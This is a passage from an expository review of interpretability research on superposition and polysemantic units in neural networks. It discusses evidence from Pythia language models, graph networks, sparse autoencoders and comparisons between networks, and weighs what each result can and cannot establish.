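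A unit may also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the right label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a unit that seemed to detect the names of hockey players, until its average activation on each token suggested that it responds to Canada. A researcher with labels for hockey and maple syrup but not for Canada might have thought this unit was polysemantic. The mistake is harder to notice when the missing concept is unfamiliar. If a unit responds to beer, yoghurt and sourdough bread, someone who has never heard of fermentation might see no connection. Someone who suspects fermentation can test the idea by checking whether the unit responds to sauerkraut but not to raw cabbage.

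### What a linear map can separate

When the only problem is that features are not aligned with the units, we can separate them by recombining the units. Suppose one unit carries A + B and another carries A − B. Half the sum of the two activations is A, and half the difference is B. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale.

The test should allow any linear map, meaning any set of weighted sums of the units, because a rotation preserves the angles between directions and so cannot always separate the features. If the first unit carries A + 0.8B and the second carries 0.6B, the directions for A and B are about 37 degrees apart, and no rotation can put each on its own axis. A more general linear map can recover both features by dividing the second activation by 0.6 to get B, then subtracting 0.8B from the first to get A.

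No linear map can exactly recover three independent features from two units, because any three weighted sums of the same two numbers obey a fixed relation. In the triangle with three features in two units, for example, the three readouts always add up to zero before the ReLU, but the features can take any values. This argument requires independent features, because correlated features may vary mostly along a few directions, which a linear map can recover.

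Approximate recovery is much easier in wide layers. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. If ten other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a readout is typically about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost always distinguish a present feature from an absent one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and make available to a linear readout grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at once.

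The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read out. Shi and colleagues report that when up to k features are active at once, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of k. Methods that search for the sparsest set of features that fits the activations need a width that grows only in proportion to k, given suitable feature directions. A layer may therefore represent a feature that a linear readout fails to find.

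These results suggest testing for superposition directly by comparing the number of features that can be recovered separately with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues call the ratio of features to dimensions the packing degree, counting only features whose directions overlap. This ratio cannot exceed 1 when all the directions are at right angles.

A single unit's clusters don't show how many features its layer represents, because they stay the same whether the layer's other units represent ten features or ten thousand. Even two perfectly separated clusters therefore can't establish superposition.

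### Sharing without a shortage

Features can share a unit even when there are enough units for each to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random initial weights. By chance, each feature begins with a slightly stronger link to one unit than to the others. If training favours sparse activations, it strengthens this link and weakens the rest. Two features with their strongest initial link to the same unit can therefore both end up represented by it. Noise in the units' activations can have a similar effect.

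With m units, the chance that two given features have the same strongest unit is 1/m, so n features produce about n²/2m such pairs. In a toy model, about half of these pairs should survive training. These are the pairs whose features push the unit in opposite directions, which lets a ReLU at the output separate them. For 256 features, this predicts 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The numbers in trained networks were close to these predictions.

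This model assumes that two features never appear in the same input, so sharing a unit doesn't hurt performance. If they sometimes appeared together, their effects would cancel, and training would favor separating them. The assumption is reasonable for concepts like dice and poetry, which rarely occur together, but less so for common concepts.

Incidental sharing can also prevent a linear map from separating features. Two features that push the same unit in opposite directions overlap completely, so no linear map can separate them. Linear maps also fail when features outnumber dimensions, so a failure to separate two features can show that their directions overlap, but not that the layer had too few dimensions.

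Widening a layer does not easily distinguish the two causes either, since it should reduce both kinds of sharing. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split units into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. Measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, and random splits worked almost as well as chosen ones. Either a shortage of units or chance collisions could explain this result. If a shortage were the only cause, sharing should disappear once there are enough units for all the features, whereas incidental sharing should decline gradually.

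Overlap can also come from the way a network computes its features. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The networks had to recognise graphs containing both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. Each layer had 16 channels, four times the number of shapes. For each shape, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to find the direction that best indicates whether a point belongs to that shape.

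In networks that average over the points, at least two of the four directions were nearly parallel in 44% to 88% of training runs, depending on the design. Pertl and colleagues say this happens because detecting loops of similar length relies on many of the same short walks through the graph. They call the result superposition, although the layer had more than enough dimensions to keep the four directions separate.

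Some of these overlaps may reflect a single feature. Pertl and colleagues kept any probe that scored at least 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A direction that indicated only whether a point belongs to a loop could pass this threshold for several shapes. Near-parallel probes are therefore weak evidence that the network represents the shapes separately.

### Compound words in language models

The evidence is stronger for the early layers of language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, classifiers that detect a property from only a few units. A probe limited to one unit finds the unit that best detects the property.

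Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when apart. A Pythia model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens and has to combine them. The researchers looked for units that respond to the two words in sequence but not to either word paired with a different one. For each compound word, they found many individual units that made this distinction almost perfectly.

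On a wider range of texts, the same units responded to many unrelated sequences. One unit in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which is probably the beginning of "International Covenant". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this unit most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Clustering these 20 examples would have produced one dominant group and missed most of what the unit responds to.

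Although each unit is ambiguous, several together can identify a compound word. Gurnee and colleagues found three units in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other sequences, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. For example, suppose each unit has an activation of 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for other sequences, and no other sequence activates more than one of the three units. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else.

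Word sequences suit this arrangement because only one two-word sequence can end at a given token. Two such features are never active at the same position, so the network doesn't have to distinguish one strong feature from two weaker ones. Theory also shows that a layer can detect more pairs than it has units. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Adler and Shavit (2024) that detects any chosen list of pairs when at most two inputs are active. The number of units required grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of pairs.

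Gurnee and colleagues tested whether their result might come from features that are simply rotated relative to the units. They compared the 50 units that best detected a compound word with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. The units were more accurate, so their axes matter, which is evidence against an arbitrary rotation of the features.

By contrast, Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that the top examples for random directions form coherent patterns about as often as those for trained units. The two results are compatible because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

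Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence of superposition in the weights. In an idealised model of units that detect many sequences in superposition, each unit has large incoming weights and a large negative bias, which keeps it inactive unless the right tokens occur together. They found that this pattern was much stronger in the early layers of all seven Pythia models, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use considerably more superposition than the rest.

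But a unit with only one feature can have the same pattern. If a unit has weights of 10 on both "social" and "security" and a bias of −15, the sum is 5 when both words are present and −5 when only one is. The unit is active only for the full compound, with no superposition. The pattern may therefore show where the network detects combinations of tokens, rather than how many combinations share a unit.

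The compound words alone also do not meet the strict definition of superposition, since 21 features are far fewer than the units in any of these layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating superposition conclusively requires finding more features than units. They argue that there must be more, because GPT-3, for example, probably stores information about more people than it has units (roughly 5 million). This is plausible, but the argument concerns a whole network, not a single layer. A model could also represent some people by combining features for first names and surnames, without a separate feature for each person.

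Features per dimension are easiest to count at the output of a language model. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 numbers to score about 50,000 possible next tokens, so if each token is a feature, there are about 65 features per dimension. Shi and colleagues review work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who treat tokens this way and predict that error should fall in proportion to 1/width if the features overlap roughly at random. In several open language models, error fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, close to the prediction. Liu and colleagues did not measure the middle layers, where researchers usually look for mixed units.

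### Units that seem to carry one concept

The Pythia models also have units that appear to be disentangled, mostly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that respond to the general context of a text, such as its language. They found one that responds to French and another that is active on the word "return" only in Go code. Such features may have their own units to avoid interference, because the language of a text affects the prediction of almost every word in it. In toy models, the most important features similarly tend to have their own dimensions.

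Setting the activation of a single French unit to zero on every token raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, while other languages were almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 units, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. The largest model may have many other units that carry the same information, so French may be just as important to it.

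Even with this result, it is hard to prove that the unit carries only one concept, partly because it is unclear what counts as French. The unit also responds to French names in texts in other languages, which could be an exception or part of a broader concept that includes France. Computer code raises a similar problem, since many units for code stay inactive on comments within it.

Rare concepts cause a more serious problem. If a unit also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of one million will miss it about 90% of the time. Ablation will also miss it if the concept does not appear in the test texts. Sampled text therefore cannot completely rule out a second concept, although one clear counterexample can show that a unit is mixed.

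High accuracy on a label does not rule out superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other, randomly chosen text with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among ordinary tokens that they hardly affected the score. Section titles are related to paper titles, but an unrelated concept that was equally rare could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

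### What sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations using more features than the layer has dimensions. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models with this method, and Barez and colleagues write that many are much closer to monosemantic than individual units are. If each of these features were a separate feature of the network, their number would provide the missing count and establish superposition.

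However, the researcher chooses the number of features before training the autoencoder. If a layer represents 1,000 features, an autoencoder with room for 10,000 could split a feature for dogs into separate features for different breeds. Barez and colleagues also point out that such methods can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common tests as fully trained ones.

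Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders can also mix correlated features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that even uncorrelated features can be mixed if they often occur together. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81%. The mixing happens because the autoencoder must approximate the activations accurately with only a few active features.

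Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much mixing remains in the features of sparse autoencoders. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units. The share fell to 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and was lower for one with about 65,000.

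They also calculated a separability score, which is 0 when a unit's activations look the same for every label and 1 when the activations for different labels do not overlap.

| Texts | Original units | Autoencoder, 16,000 features | Autoencoder, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by part of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Names by type | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| News by topic | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
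| Messages by emotion | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia articles by type | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The autoencoders separated the labels better on all five sets of texts, but far from completely. The scores may exaggerate the improvement, because any feature that is active for only one label scores 1, and this can easily happen when a feature is rarely active.

The improvement also does not distinguish superposition from rotated features. The original "units" here are components of the model's hidden state, whose axes have no special role. Features that were only rotated relative to these axes would look mixed, and an autoencoder could separate them even if there were fewer features than dimensions.

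Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the model while preserving the others. Their own method reduces an activation more when it is more typical of the target concept. This method worked better on autoencoder features than on the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead set the most relevant features to zero, the autoencoder did better in only 19 of 40. If each feature carried a single concept, removing whole features should also have been more precise than removing whole units.

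Another approach is to compare two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, reasoned that two networks could represent the same features but mix them differently across their units, which would make the networks look less similar than they are. For example, if a unit in one network mixes three independent features equally, its correlation with a unit that carries only one of them is 1/√3, or 0.58. Undoing the mixture in both networks should raise the measured similarity.

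The first test used toy models trained on 64 known features. When the networks had 16 or 32 units, the best one-to-one matching paired the two networks' autoencoder features much more closely than their units. The feature matching was worse with 8 units, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

They then tested pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers. The match improved in both transformer layers they examined. In ResNet-50, it improved in a late layer, shortly before the one that Wehrheim and colleagues studied, but worsened in a middle layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

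Superposition predicts that two networks will match better once their features are separated, but rotation could produce the same result. If the networks represented the same few features with different rotations, their units would match poorly, and separating the features would improve the match. Shi and colleagues review a related study in which Liu and colleagues (2026) used a problem whose features were known and recoverable by design. The recovered features matched across networks even though the original activations did not. The match also improved with pretrained autoencoders, but the true features were unknown in that case, so this is weaker evidence that the autoencoders had recovered the networks' features.

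Linear regression provides a stricter comparison because it can undo a rotation. If two networks represent the same features without superposition, the units of one should predict the units of the other, and autoencoder features should predict them little better. Longon and colleagues found that autoencoder features from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. This result is harder to explain by rotation alone. But an autoencoder also supplies more predictors than there are units and applies a non-linear function, so it might improve prediction even if the activations were not in superposition.

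Longon and colleagues used one network's autoencoder features to predict the other's, and the results were worse than with the original units in every case except the largest toy model. The prediction should have been easy if both autoencoders had recovered the same underlying features. They attribute the poor results to errors that accumulate from approximating both networks. They also acknowledge that in the image networks, the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of undoing superposition.
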